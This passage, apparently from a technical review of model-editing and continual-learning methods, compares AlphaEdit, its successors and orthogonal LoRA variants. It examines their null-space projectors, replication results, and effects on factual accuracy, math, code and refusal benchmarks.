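Fang and colleagues' results left open how much of AlphaEdit's advantage comes from the projector and how much from the penalty. The comparison with MEMIT helps answer this. On Llama 3 and Qwen3, MEMIT with the penalty but no projector still worked after 5,000 edits, by which point AlphaEdit had collapsed. On GPT-J, the projector clearly helped. On ZsRE, MEMIT with the penalty reached 93.2% on Llama 3 after 10,000 edits, against 96.6% for BetaEdit and zero for AlphaEdit. A fixed, approximate projector can therefore be worse than none, depending on the model.

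BetaEdit also disturbs related facts. Llama 3's top answer was correct on 21.8% of the specificity prompts before editing and on 10.2% after 10,000 edits. Its MMLU score held up much better, at 57.4%.

Liu and colleagues tested the two changes by removing one at a time. On Llama 3 with CounterFact, removing either the preservation term or the refreshed projector left efficacy at zero and the MMLU score at 10% after 5,000 edits. On GPT-J, removing either one made little difference. Adding a refreshed projector, which covers past edits, also kept MEMIT and two related editors working after 10,000 edits.

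### Edits that share a key

All of these results depend on looking up each fact at the last token of its subject. Liu and colleagues also tried the last token of the whole prompt, but it is often a common word such as "is", so many edits have nearly the same key. On Llama 3, efficacy was 54.7% after 300 edits, even with the penalty for earlier edits, and zero after 2,000.

This happens because a protected key can't get a new output. Two facts about the same subject also share a key, so they conflict in the same way. If a company gets a new chief executive and then moves its headquarters, the second edit has to change an output that the first edit protects. CounterFact and ZsRE mostly avoid the problem because each edit has a different subject, but a real list of corrections would probably repeat subjects.

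### The replication

Suresh and Hariharan ran Fang and colleagues' released code in batches of 100 and scored CounterFact as they had, by asking which of two candidate answers is more probable. After confirming the published scores at 2,000 edits, they continued to 10,000, with these results for efficacy on CounterFact:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 99.25% | 49.02% | 69.35% |
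| GPT-J | 99.80% | 48.28% | 97.83% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.50% | 49.22% | 48.48% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 97.45% | 48.24% | 47.51% |

They take the drop at 5,000 edits as a sign of a common limit, perhaps a null space that has filled up, and leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real. The recovery almost certainly isn't real. The standard errors they report imply that each score covers every edit made so far. If 97.83% of 10,000 edits work, then at least 95% of the first 5,000 work, yet only 48% of those worked when the model had received no other edits. AlphaEdit never reapplies an old edit, so it has no way to restore the ones that had failed.

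The 5,000-edit column looks more like the result of a faulty run or faulty scoring. Sugawara and Okada measured 97.08% efficacy after 5,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT2-XL, though they used larger batches. On Suresh and Hariharan's own tests of general ability, Llama 3 still performed fairly well after 5,000 edits.

The figure for Llama 3 at 10,000 edits is better supported. In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) also used batches of 100. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, they found an efficacy of 66.78%, a generalization of 58.27% and a specificity of 51.79%, compared with Suresh and Hariharan's 69.35%, 60.75% and 52.86%.

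General abilities declined too. Llama 3's MMLU score (an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1) fell from 0.61 to 0.52 after 5,000 edits, 0.19 after 7,000 and 0.11 after 10,000. The smaller Llama 3.2 (3B) fell from 0.54 to 0.16 after only 1,000 edits, although its efficacy was still 97.45% at 2,000. Suresh and Hariharan conclude that none of the models collapsed abruptly, but the drop in Llama 3.2's MMLU score contradicts this.

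They also ran XSTest, which mixes prompts a model should refuse with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama 3 scored 0.84 both before editing and after 5,000 edits, then 0.33 at 6,000 and at every later checkpoint. The edits were ordinary factual ones, so a developer could damage a model's judgment about refusals without training on anything unsafe. The preservation set contains only Wikipedia facts, and nothing in AlphaEdit specifically protects refusals. But the drop doesn't show that the model began to comply with harmful requests, because a model that gives every prompt the same label has an average F1 of 0.33 on a balanced two-class test, whether it refuses everything, answers everything or produces nonsense. The other three models scored about 0.4 before any editing, so their scores had little room to fall.

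### Phi-3 and Gemma-2

AlphaEdit worked on some newer models. Efficacy on CounterFact after 2,000 edits was 99.80% on Qwen2.5 (3B) and 91.70% on Llama 3.2 (1B). It failed on Microsoft's Phi-3 (3.8B), with 48.85%, and on Google's Gemma-2 (2B), with 45.25%, both close to the 50% expected by chance. On ZsRE, where chance does not give 50%, the two models scored 0.00% and 0.43%. Gemma-2's efficacy on CounterFact had been 12.8% before editing, but as it rose, specificity fell from 86.08% to 55.24%. A model that could no longer tell the old answer from the new one would show both changes, so the higher efficacy does not necessarily indicate partial success.

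Suresh and Hariharan suggest a different cause for each model. Phi-3 stores several matrices fused into one, which they think may mislead the search for the layer and token that hold a fact. They didn't test this, and it seems doubtful, because a fused matrix is the separate ones stacked together and computes the same thing. Their results for the unedited Phi-3 are more informative. After "The capital of France is", it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.00014 and "Berlin" 0.00017, and its efficacy was already 46.35%. Phi-3 is instruction-tuned and may not complete bare sentences, in which case the CounterFact test can't measure an edit to it.

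Gemma-2 rescales the feed-forward output to a standard size before adding it to the vector that the next layer receives. AlphaEdit assumes that a change to the output reaches that vector unaltered, so the rescaling is a plausible reason the edits miss their targets. It doesn't affect the protection of sampled keys when the projector is exact, because an output that the edit leaves unchanged is also the same after rescaling. With leakage, the effect on old knowledge is harder to predict.

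One discrepancy with the original results remains unexplained. Fang and colleagues also score an edited model's text for fluency (how varied the wording is) and consistency (how well a passage about the subject matches reference texts for the new fact). On Llama 3 they reported a consistency of 32.40, but Suresh and Hariharan got 3.44. Part of the cause may be a text-generation function in the released code that mishandles prompts of different lengths. When Suresh and Hariharan replaced it, the unedited models came closer to the published scores, but the edited ones still wrote incoherent text. They couldn't determine whether the editing or the code was the cause. Lyu and colleagues' results are evidence against the editing being the cause. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3.2 (3B), they found a consistency of 32.92, while the replication got 1.77 for the same model.

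### Why the two sets of figures differ

Llama 3's efficacy after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits is zero in Liu and colleagues' test and 69% in the replication. Much of the gap comes from the scoring, because a broken model scores about zero on Liu and colleagues' top-choice test but about 50% on the replication's two-way test. If the edits that still work always pass the two-way test and the rest pass half the time, a score of 69% means only about 39% of the edits work.

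Batch size also matters. Editing ten thousand facts in batches of 100 takes 100 updates, each of which fits its hundred facts jointly. Editing them one at a time takes 10,000 updates, and each can disturb all the earlier ones. After Lyu and colleagues made 2,000 single AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3, accuracy on the first 100 had dropped by 53%. With batches of 100, nearly 99% of all 2,000 edits were still in place at the end. A developer who corrects facts as they come in is closer to the single-edit setting.

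### Moving the protected space

Like BetaEdit, EvoEdit extends the projector to past edits, but it does so after every batch and without recomputing the whole projector. It multiplies the batch's keys by the current projector P, which leaves the part of each key that is not yet protected. From these parts it computes perpendicular unit directions, drops those that the keys barely use, and makes the rest the columns of a matrix Q. The new projector is P − QQᵀ. If EvoEdit drops no directions, the new projector blocks everything the old one blocked, plus every direction in the batch's keys.

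In the original three-dimensional example, with only (1,0,0) and (1,1,0) protected, protecting one edit at (1,0,1) uses up the only free direction, and the projector becomes zero. Real layers have more directions, but still a limited number. The edited matrices in GPT2-XL have 6,400 inputs, so fully protecting 10,000 edits with independent keys is impossible. Those in Llama 3 have 14,336 inputs, but the Wikipedia sample already occupies many of the available directions.

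Lyu and colleagues prove that EvoEdit's protection is exact without truncation, and they bound the error when it drops small directions. Their proof assumes an exact projector for the old knowledge, which a full-rank covariance doesn't allow. The bound therefore covers only interference between edits, and edits still leak onto the Wikipedia sample as in AlphaEdit. EvoEdit did well in practice, with 98.29% efficacy and 63.91% specificity after 10,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100. These figures aren't comparable to BetaEdit's 73.2%, which comes from single edits and the top-choice test.

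In *LOKI*, Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) replace the knowledge sample with the null space of the weight matrix W, the directions that W maps to zero. For each edit, LOKI selects layers and recomputes their null spaces. This avoids computing the Wikipedia statistics, which they report took about 56 hours on one GPU for Llama 3. Llama 3's edited matrices have 14,336 inputs and only 4,096 outputs, so each null space has at least 10,240 dimensions, however many edits are made.

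To justify the choice, Eskandar and colleagues prove that W maps to zero every direction that its training inputs never used, because gradient descent changes W only along its inputs. The proof applies to weights that start at zero, since random starting weights keep their component along unused directions unless something else removes it. The theorem also does not guarantee that a direction in W's null space is unused, because the null space can include directions that the training inputs did use.

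The evidence for LOKI is therefore empirical. W's null space is closer to AlphaEdit's than a random subspace of the same size. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3, removing the projection lowered LOKI's score for preserving unrelated answers from 0.88 to 0.49. With the projection, LOKI averaged 0.89 over the three editing measures, compared with 0.76 for AlphaEdit. The longest test had 1,000 edits, well below the range where the other methods broke down.

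### Merging edits from several editors

The projection can also fail when several parties edit separate copies of a model and combine their updates. Hospitals, for example, might want to do this to pool their corrections without showing them to each other. Sugawara and Okada split 5,000 edits to GPT2-XL among ten clients, each of which used AlphaEdit, and merged the updates with the rule from an existing method, CollabEdit. This rule multiplies each client's update on the right by a weighting matrix M. An AlphaEdit update has the form DP, so the weighted update is DPM. Because this no longer ends in P, its product with the protected keys needn't be zero. In the example, if the third row of M is (0.2, 0, 0.8), the harmless update r(0,0,1) becomes r(0.2,0,0.8), which moves the output for the protected key (1,0,0) by 0.2r.

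In the experiment, the part of the merged update outside the null space was 14% as large as the whole update. Efficacy was 79.69%, compared with 97.08% when all the facts were edited in one place, and specificity fell from 64.43% to 60.24%. Plain averaging keeps the update inside the null space, because adding updates or scaling them by a number preserves the form DP. But it shrinks every edit to a tenth of its size, and its efficacy was 31.23%.

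FedAlphaEdit's merging rule keeps P at the end. Each client also sends a matrix that summarizes its projected keys, and the server uses these matrices to undo the clients' separate scalings and apply a single joint one. If all clients edit one layer of the same model in a single step, the result is identical to editing all the facts together. With five layers the match is only approximate, because each client's changes to the lower layers alter the keys that reach the higher ones. Efficacy with five layers was 94.67% and specificity was 66.38%.

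## Knowledge outside the sample: the Moir experiments

Leakage and faulty merging disturb knowledge that an editor sampled and tried to protect, but the sample leaves out most of what a model can do. AlphaEdit builds its projector from Wikipedia text, but a user may ask the edited model to solve an equation or write a Python function.

In the three-dimensional example, the protected keys were (1,0,0) and (1,1,0), and the projected update was r(0,0,1). Suppose a line of program code produces the key (0,1,0.2), which is not in the sample. One part of it, (0,1,0), lies in the span of the protected keys, so the update has no effect on that part. The rest, (0,0,0.2), lies outside the span, and the output moves by 0.2r. In general, the output at an input x moves by

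(W + DP)x − Wx = D(Px)

where Px is the part of x outside the sampled span. If Px is small, one edit does little harm, but the shifts can add up over thousands of edits, as they do for leakage on sampled keys. The usual specificity score can't detect this damage, because it asks about facts of the same kind as the edited ones.

### Text that the model writes itself

*Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Wikipedia sample with text generated by the model to be edited. The model starts from one token picked at random from its vocabulary and continues for up to 256 tokens. Repeating this 100,000 times without filtering the results gives 17 to 25 million tokens, depending on the model, while their Wikipedia sample of 100,000 articles has 54.8 million. They then run the generated text through the model and average kkᵀ over every token position in each layer they plan to edit. The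 editing method stays the same.

The random first token matters because chat models tend to start their texts the same way. When Kwon and colleagues gave OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, only the start-of-text marker, more than 52% of its texts began with the same marker for an assistant's turn. Many of them were worked math problems, refusals or polite explanations. With a random first token, the texts included database queries, C++ code, French prose and quiz questions.

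Because the covariance is an average, a subject's share of the sample also affects whether its directions are protected. Suppose only math text uses a certain direction, math keys have an average squared component of 1 along it, and math makes up 0.6% of the sample. The direction's eigenvalue is then 0.006, so a threshold of 0.005 would protect it but a threshold of 0.02 would not.

Kwon and colleagues argue that even a model's original training data is the wrong sample, because later training on conversations changes what the model does. They could test this on OLMo 2 because its developers published their training data. They made 2,000 edits at once with MEMIT, varying only the text used to compute the covariance, and tested the model on GSM8K's math problems and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

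| Source of the covariance | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 77.3% | 39.0% |
| Wikipedia, the usual 2020 copy | 35.2% | 14.0% |
| Wikipedia, from OLMo's developers | 37.8% | 23.2% |
| OLMo 2's training mixture | 48.5% | 23.8% |
| Moir | 48.3% | 26.8% |

The math scores support the idea that the sample's subject matter affects the results. The programming scores support it much less, since switching from one copy of Wikipedia to another produced nearly all of the gain from the full training mixture. Moir's lead over the second Wikipedia copy is six problems out of 164. Moir's edits also succeeded less often than those made with the usual Wikipedia text (77% efficacy against 83%).

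As further evidence that Moir's text matches the model better, they compare how predictable the model finds various texts. By this measure, Wikipedia is three to four times as far from the conversation data as Moir's text is. But two equally predictable texts can use different directions in a layer, and the projector depends only on the directions.

### AlphaEdit with two different samples

The main experiments used the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 (7B), Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen3 (8B). With AlphaEdit, Kwon and colleagues either solved for 5,000 to 20,000 CounterFact edits in one batch or made 100 to 5,000 edits one at a time. Afterwards the models took six tests:

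- MMLU
- GSM8K
- HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible continuation of a passage
- WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to
- ARC, a set of school science questions
- HumanEval

The preservation score is the harmonic mean of the six results, so it is close to zero if any one of them is. The unedited models' scores in this table follow from their separate test results.

| Model | Unedited | 10,000 edits at once, Wikipedia | 10,000 edits at once, Moir | 5,000 single edits, Wikipedia | 5,000 single edits, Moir |
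|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.609 | 0.612 | 0.614 | 0.604 | 0.607 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.682 | 0.668 | 0.670 | 0.651 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3 | 0.690 | 0.105 | 0.605 | 0.012 | 0.450 |

The source of the text made almost no difference on OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, but a very large one on Qwen3. Kwon and colleagues summarize the batch results for Qwen3 as a score of about 0.20 with Wikipedia text and 0.60 with Moir's. After 10,000 edits at once, Qwen3's GSM8K accuracy fell from 88.2% to 2.6% with Wikipedia text and to 75.9% with Moir's. Its HumanEval accuracy fell from 62.2% to 9.1% with Wikipedia text and to 50.0% with Moir's. After 5,000 single edits with Wikipedia text, Qwen3 solved 0.2% of the GSM8K math problems.

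According to Kwon and colleagues, Wikipedia text protects encyclopedic abilities and leaves math and code exposed. But with Wikipedia text, Qwen3's MMLU score still fell from 73.0% to 48.9% and its ARC score from 56.5% to 35.2% after the 10,000 edits, so the projector didn't protect exam knowledge either. Part of the contrast with math and code comes from the tests. A model that guesses on MMLU still gets 25%, while GSM8K and HumanEval require a complete written answer and have no such minimum. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a score near zero could mean the model has lost either the ability to reason or just the ability to format an answer.

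Moir's text also lowers specificity, which the preservation score does not measure. After 5,000 single edits, specificity was 45.1% with Moir's text and 60.5% with Wikipedia text on OLMo 2, 43.3% and 53.6% on Llama 3.1, and 36.9% and 57.3% on Qwen3. The CounterFact specificity prompts are about the kinds of people and places common in Wikipedia, so a Wikipedia sample probably covers their keys better. On Llama 3.1, edits also succeeded slightly less often with Moir's text, and the preservation score rose by only 0.01, so the change made results worse overall.

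### Why the models differ

Some of the stability on OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 comes from failed edits, which changed the models less and so damaged less of their other knowledge. After 100 single edits, Llama 3.1 gave the right target tokens 46.5% of the time with either sample, while Qwen3 always did. After 10,000 edits at once with Wikipedia text, the figures were 36% for OLMo 2, 46% for Llama 3.1 and 62% for Qwen3.

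Lower edit success explains part of Moir's advantage on Qwen3 as well, but only in the batch tests. After 10,000 batch edits, the model got 47% of the target tokens right with Moir's text and 62% with Wikipedia's. After 5,000 single edits, it got 85% right with Moir's text and 81% with Wikipedia's, and Moir's text still preserved far more.

MEMIT's results on Qwen3 show that the Wikipedia sample can't be the whole cause of the collapse. After 5,000 single edits with the same Wikipedia sample and a penalty for changing earlier edits, Qwen3 edited with MEMIT scored 74.1% on GSM8K and 0.543 on preservation. With AlphaEdit, it scored 0.2% and 0.012, although fewer of the edits had succeeded. Liu and colleagues also found that MEMIT did better than AlphaEdit on a smaller Qwen3. A likely reason is that math and code rely on directions below the threshold, where MEMIT still penalizes changes to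 old outputs and AlphaEdit doesn't. But MEMIT isn't safer in general, since with Wikipedia text its preservation score fell to nearly zero on OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 within 200 single edits.

Different thresholds may also explain why AlphaEdit did not collapse after 5,000 single edits on Llama 3.1 in these experiments, while Liu and colleagues found that it had collapsed on Llama 3 by that point. Kwon and colleagues chose a threshold for each model from four values between 0.0005 and 0.02. A low threshold makes edits harder, which would fit the low edit success on Llama 3.1.

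At AlphaEdit's default threshold, the projector may do very little on Llama 3. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that only a few dozen of the 14,336 input directions in a Llama 3 (8B) layer had eigenvalues above the threshold, so the projector was almost the identity matrix, which changes nothing. When they removed the projector and kept the ridge term, efficacy, generalization and specificity stayed almost the same across most ridge strengths. The ridge strength, however, determined whether the editor worked or collapsed. Lowering the threshold improved specificity but reduced efficacy and generalization.

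If a projector removes only a few dozen directions, replacing the text used to compute it can't matter much. The finding also offers another explanation for the good general scores that Fang and colleagues reported after 3,000 edits. The ridge term may have kept the total change small, whether or not the Wikipedia sample spanned the directions that other tasks use.

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the structure of GPT-J's weights suits AlphaEdit's geometry, but they did not test this. Kwon and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. They also warn that heavy reinforcement learning can narrow what a model writes, so the text it generates might miss rare skills.

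### How large the sample has to be

Fang and colleagues tested the effect of AlphaEdit's sample size by cutting the 100,000 Wikipedia triples in steps to 10,000. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, efficacy fell only from 98.90% to 95.21%, but specificity fell from 67.88% to 56.12%. ZsRE specificity fell from 32.55% to 25.89%. With a smaller sample, the projector restricts edits less, and the edits damage more related facts. They report similar declines for GPT-J and GPT2-XL, although several of those scores are identical to the second decimal at 20,000 and 10,000 triples, which looks like a copying error.

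MEMIT seems to need much less text than the 44 million or so tokens it normally uses, which take 36 hours to process for GPT-J on one GPU. In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) noted that MEMIT has to invert a matrix, which requires about as many independent keys as the layer has inputs, or 16,384 for GPT-J. A sample of twice this number, less than 0.08% of the usual text, matched the full sample on CounterFact. Llama 2 (7B) needed about ten times its minimum, or 0.25% of the usual text. They applied at most 1,024 edits, in a single batch, and did not test sequential editing or general abilities, where a small sample would do the most harm.

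The two results are compatible if what matters is the number of independent keys relative to the layer's width. If each triple supplies one key, 10,000 triples leave at least 4,336 of Llama 3's 14,336 input directions unused. MEMIT would then fail visibly if it had only a few facts to edit, because its matrix would have no inverse. AlphaEdit would still run, treating the unused directions as free to change. Width can't be the only factor, though, because specificity had already dropped to 63.51% at 50,000 triples.

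FisherEdit, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, needs even fewer examples. Instead of using a projector, it penalizes changes to each weight according to how strongly that weight affects the model's loss on a sample of MMLU questions. With samples of 50 to 2,000 questions, its average editing score on Llama 3 stayed between 87.94% and 88.67%. In a run of 1,000 edits, its specificity was 75.68%, compared with 72.22% for the same method with an equal penalty on every weight, which needs no sample. The sample therefore added only about 3.5 points at this scale. AlphaEdit's specificity was 73.25%.

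### Whether editing needs the covariance

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) goes further and replaces the covariance with the identity matrix, reporting no loss of unrelated knowledge. For a single fact with key k, ROME's formula then becomes

D = rkᵀ / (kᵀk)

In the three-dimensional example this gives the unprojected update, which shifted the outputs for both protected keys by r/2. The method can therefore be safe only if the keys of different facts are already nearly perpendicular, as the paper argues they are. It also argues that the inverse covariance magnifies small differences between wordings, so an edit made with a plain statement can fail when a user asks a question. Moir's MEMIT results are evidence against dropping the covariance on every model, since changing only the covariance changed how much math ability survived.

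In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) still use a preservation set, but their constraint is looser than preserving a layer's outputs. The developer supplies examples that represent the abilities to keep, and the method blocks updates in directions where the loss on those examples curves sharply. An update may change a layer's outputs as long as the loss barely changes. They prove that, for one layer and the same examples, every update in the exact null space of the keys is also in the null space of this curvature, so their method permits every update that an exact projector permits, and usually more. They report that abilities fell by less than 1% on average across their test datasets.

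Ikram and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit is too restrictive, while Yang and colleagues found that it restricts almost nothing. The proof in *CrispEdit* concerns an exact null space, whereas Yang and colleagues measured the far larger one that AlphaEdit's threshold produces.

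## O-LoRA: separate adapter subspaces for successive instruction tasks

AlphaEdit and competing methods compute an update from a formula, whereas fine-tuning takes many training steps. Developers often fine-tune the same model repeatedly, for example on medical questions and later on legal ones. Researchers call this continual instruction tuning when each task consists of a written instruction, a text and an expected answer. The developer usually no longer has access to the data from earlier tasks, and at test time the model has to answer without knowing which task a question belongs to.

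Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced O-LoRA, short for orthogonal low-rank adaptation, in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*. It trains a new LoRA adapter for each task and freezes the adapters of earlier tasks. All the adapters stay active for every input, so after t tasks a weight matrix has become

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₜAₜ

### The penalty on overlap

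The rows of A determine which inputs an adapter responds to, and the columns of B determine which directions in the output it can change. While training the adapter for task t, O-LoRA adds to the loss

λ · (‖B₁ᵀBₜ‖² + … + ‖Bₜ₋₁ᵀBₜ‖²)

The O-LoRA paper swaps the letters A and B. A 2025 successor, *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning*, writes the penalty as it appears here. Each entry of BᵢᵀBₜ is the inner product of one old column and one new column, so the penalty is zero when every output direction of the new adapter is perpendicular to every output direction of the old ones. Some overlap can remain, because the penalty discourages overlap but does not project it out. The penalty weight λ was usually 0.5, but on the longest task sequences the team set it separately for each task, at values from 0.02 to 5.

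The justification comes from orthogonal gradient descent, an older method that stores the gradients of earlier tasks. A small update D changes the loss on an old task by about the inner product of D with that task's gradient G. If every column of G is a linear combination of the columns of the old adapter B₁, and B₁ᵀB₂ = 0, then the inner product of G with the new update B₂A₂ is zero. O-LoRA therefore needs no stored gradients if the columns of B₁ span those of G, as Wang, Chen and colleagues hypothesize. The argument also covers only small updates.

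### Results on five and fifteen tasks

The shorter benchmark has five text-classification datasets, which cover news topics, question topics, encyclopedia categories and two kinds of product and business reviews. The longer one has fifteen datasets, with 1,000 training examples each, and adds tasks such as reading comprehension and recognizing paraphrases. The score is the average accuracy on all the tasks after the model has learned the last one. These are the results for T5-large, a text-to-text model from Google, averaged over three task orders:

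| Method | Five tasks | Fifteen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter, trained on each task in turn | 43.7% | 1.6% |
| A new adapter per task, no penalty | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| O-LoRA | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| A separate model for each task | 70.0% | 78.1% |
| One model trained on all tasks together | 80.0% | 76.5% |

Most of the gain over a single adapter comes from freezing the old adapters and adding new ones. The penalty adds 9.4 points on five tasks and 8.4 on fifteen. The paper's text claims an improvement of more than 24% over the best earlier method, LFPT5, but its table lists LFPT5 at 72.7% on five tasks and 69.2% on fifteen, and LFPT5 beat O-LoRA on one of the three five-task orders.

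With LLaMA-7B, a larger model from Meta, O-LoRA reached 76.1% on the five tasks, one point below the score from training on all of them together. O-LoRA also preserved more general knowledge than the other adapter methods, as measured by MMLU exam questions. A LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on general instructions scored 37.5% on MMLU. After training on the five classification tasks, it scored 23.3% with a single adapter (no better than guessing), 28.6% with separate adapters and 33.6% with O-LoRA.

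### Adapters perpendicular to each other, not to the inputs

O-LoRA's penalty doesn't keep the layer's output on old inputs unchanged. Suppose a layer takes two-dimensional inputs, the old adapter responds to the direction (1, 0), and the new one responds to the perpendicular direction (0, 1). Inputs from the old task need not lie exactly along (1, 0). If one of them is (1, 0.3), the new adapter adds 0.3 times what it would add for the input (0, 1).

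O-LoRA allows even more than this, because its penalty constrains the columns of B and leaves the rows of A free. Two adapters can both respond to (1,0), one by changing the first output coordinate and the other by changing the second. The penalty is then zero, yet the new adapter still acts at nearly full strength on every input of the old task. The penalty protects only the component of the output along the old adapter's directions, but later layers receive the whole output. This is consistent with the team's measurements on T5-base. With the penalty, the internal vectors for old-task examples changed less when the model learned a new task, but they still changed, most in the higher layers.

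The benefit also seems to depend on the tasks. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, legal and programming data in turn, then tested it on all three subjects. A plain LoRA adapter had a combined score of 62.7, while O-LoRA had 60.1. Apparently there was little forgetting between these domains for the penalty to prevent, so it only lowered the score.

### InfLoRA: choosing A from the inputs

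To guarantee that a new adapter does nothing on old inputs, the rows of A have to be perpendicular to those inputs. Liang and Li (2024), in *InfLoRA*, build this in before training on a task starts:

1. They run the new task's data through the model and collect the layer's input vectors as the columns of a matrix H.
2. They subtract the part that lies in the old tasks' directions, which gives H − MMᵀH. The columns of M are perpendicular unit vectors that span the main directions of the old inputs.
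3. The r strongest directions of what remains become the rows of A.
4. They freeze A and train only B, which starts at zero.

Since AM = 0, training B can't change the output for any input in the span of M. Liang and Li also show that a training step on B has the same effect as a step on W with the gradient multiplied by AᵀA, which projects onto the row space of A. This is the same projection used in continual learning, restricted to r directions. Only M must be kept between tasks, so the old data can be deleted.

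In the example with the old input (1, 0.3), a new task with the input (0, 1) would get the row (−0.275, 0.917). The row's inner product with (1, 0.3) is zero, and the adapter keeps about 92% of its response to the new input.

Liang and Li tested this on images, with a pre-trained vision transformer. On ImageNet-R, a set of 200 classes of artistic images, divided into ten tasks, final accuracy was 75.65%. The best competing method had 71.89%, training without any protection 46.07%, and training on all classes together 81.14%. They then changed how A is chosen, with the images divided into twenty tasks:

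| Rows of A | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 56.17% |
| From the new task's inputs, without removing old directions | 40.73% |
| Random, with old directions removed | 68.79% |
| From the new task's inputs, with old directions removed (InfLoRA) | 71.01% |

An adapter aimed at the new inputs does worse than a random one unless the old directions are removed first, probably because new and old images have much in common. Removing those directions accounts for most of the benefit.

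### LoRA-Null: starting in the null space of activations

LoRA-Null protects what a language model learned in pre-training while the developer fine-tunes it on one new task. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Null*, take 256 examples from NQ Open, a dataset of factual questions, and collect each layer's input vectors in a matrix X. They keep the r directions that X uses least and form the projector P from them, with r usually 128. There is no threshold. They then split the weights into two parts:

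W = (W − WP) + WP

The first part stays frozen. The second has rank at most r, so it can be written exactly as a product BA, which becomes the adapter's starting point. The model therefore initially behaves exactly as before, but the adapter starts from some of the model's existing weights instead of zero.

One version trains both A and B. The guarantee then holds only at the start of training, because the gradient for A is built from the new task's input vectors, and each step can add protected directions to A's rows. The other version keeps A frozen, so AX ≈ 0 throughout training and the layer's outputs on the sample hardly change.

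Other methods start an adapter in the null space of the weights. MiLoRA uses the directions on which the weight matrix acts least, and *Null-LoRA* (2025) uses directions that the matrix maps to zero. Such directions are scarce. In the image-and-text model BLIP, the linear layers fall short of full rank by only 5% on average. *Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the AAAI version of LoRA-Null, gives two reasons for preferring the null space of the activations. A layer's weights contain information about that layer only, while its inputs also reflect the data and all the layers before it. The inputs also effectively occupy far fewer directions than the weights do, so their null space holds less of the model's knowledge.

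The first version of the paper tested knowledge with TriviaQA and NQ Open, two sets of factual questions. The table shows results for Llama 2 (7B) after fine-tuning on math, with GSM8K as the test of math skill. Adapters have rank 128 unless the table gives another rank.

| Method | TriviaQA | NQ Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.51% | 18.83% | not reported |
| LoRA | 45.95% | 1.16% | 42.99% |
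| MiLoRA | 47.02% | 3.66% | 41.47% |
| Frozen random A, rank 235 | 45.45% | 3.38% | 35.86% |
| LoRA-Null, A trained | 50.02% | 7.98% | 44.43% |
| LoRA-Null, A frozen | 51.01% | 9.78% | 39.65% |
| LoRA-Null, A frozen, rank 235 | 51.20% | 9.70% | 44.95% |

Freezing a random A helped little, so the choice of directions must explain most of the retained knowledge. But accuracy on NQ Open still fell by about half, even though the preservation set came from that dataset. The 256 questions cover only a small fraction of its facts. If each question is one sentence long, together they may also supply fewer input vectors than the layer has dimensions. In that case, the "least used" 128 directions are an arbitrary choice among many that the sample doesn't use at all.

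The advantage is also not uniform. After Llama 3 (8B) was trained on programming, MiLoRA, which uses the null space of the weights, kept more knowledge than either version of LoRA-Null (62.24% on TriviaQA, against 61.83% for the better one) and did about as well on the programming tests. The adapter with a frozen random A kept the most knowledge, 62.81%, but learned less programming.

### Room for later tasks

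As with EvoEdit's protected edits, each protected task leaves less room for later ones. O-LoRA uses up output directions slowly, since a layer with 4,096 outputs has room for 256 mutually perpendicular rank-16 adapters. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested at most fifteen tasks and list sequences of hundreds as an open question. Protecting inputs uses up directions faster, because a task's inputs may occupy many more directions than the rank of its adapter.

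Liang and Li acknowledge that the space for new tasks shrinks. They slow this by leaving more of the weaker old directions out of M, which increases leakage. Their accuracy on the same 200 classes was 77.52% with five tasks and 71.01% with twenty. Lack of room can explain only part of that drop, since accuracy without protection also fell, from 58.74% to 34.62%. Clearer evidence that protection limits new learning is that the adapter whose random rows had the old directions removed was the least accurate of the four variants on the newest task. LoRA-Null shows the same tradeoff at rank 128, where the version with A frozen kept more knowledge than the version with A trained but scored nearly five points lower on GSM8K.

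Protecting the activations of earlier tasks also causes a problem when tasks are similar. The Amazon and Yelp review tasks both require the model to judge a customer's opinion, and their texts probably produce very similar activations. If the projector protects the activations of Amazon reviews, the adapter for Yelp has little left to respond to and can't correct a mistake the model makes on both. O-LoRA is less strict because its new adapter can respond to any input, as long as it writes to different output directions from the earlier adapters. The earlier adapters also remain active, so a new task can benefit from them. This may be why O-LoRA beat separate models on the five classification tasks, several of which resemble each other, but did worse than them on the more varied set of fifteen.

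### SafeAnchor: refusals across several domains

O-LoRA can't protect a chat model's refusal behavior as an old task while the model learns new domains, because that behavior is encoded in the original weights and no earlier adapter represents it. When the model learns its first domain, the penalty has no terms, so O-LoRA is the same as plain LoRA.

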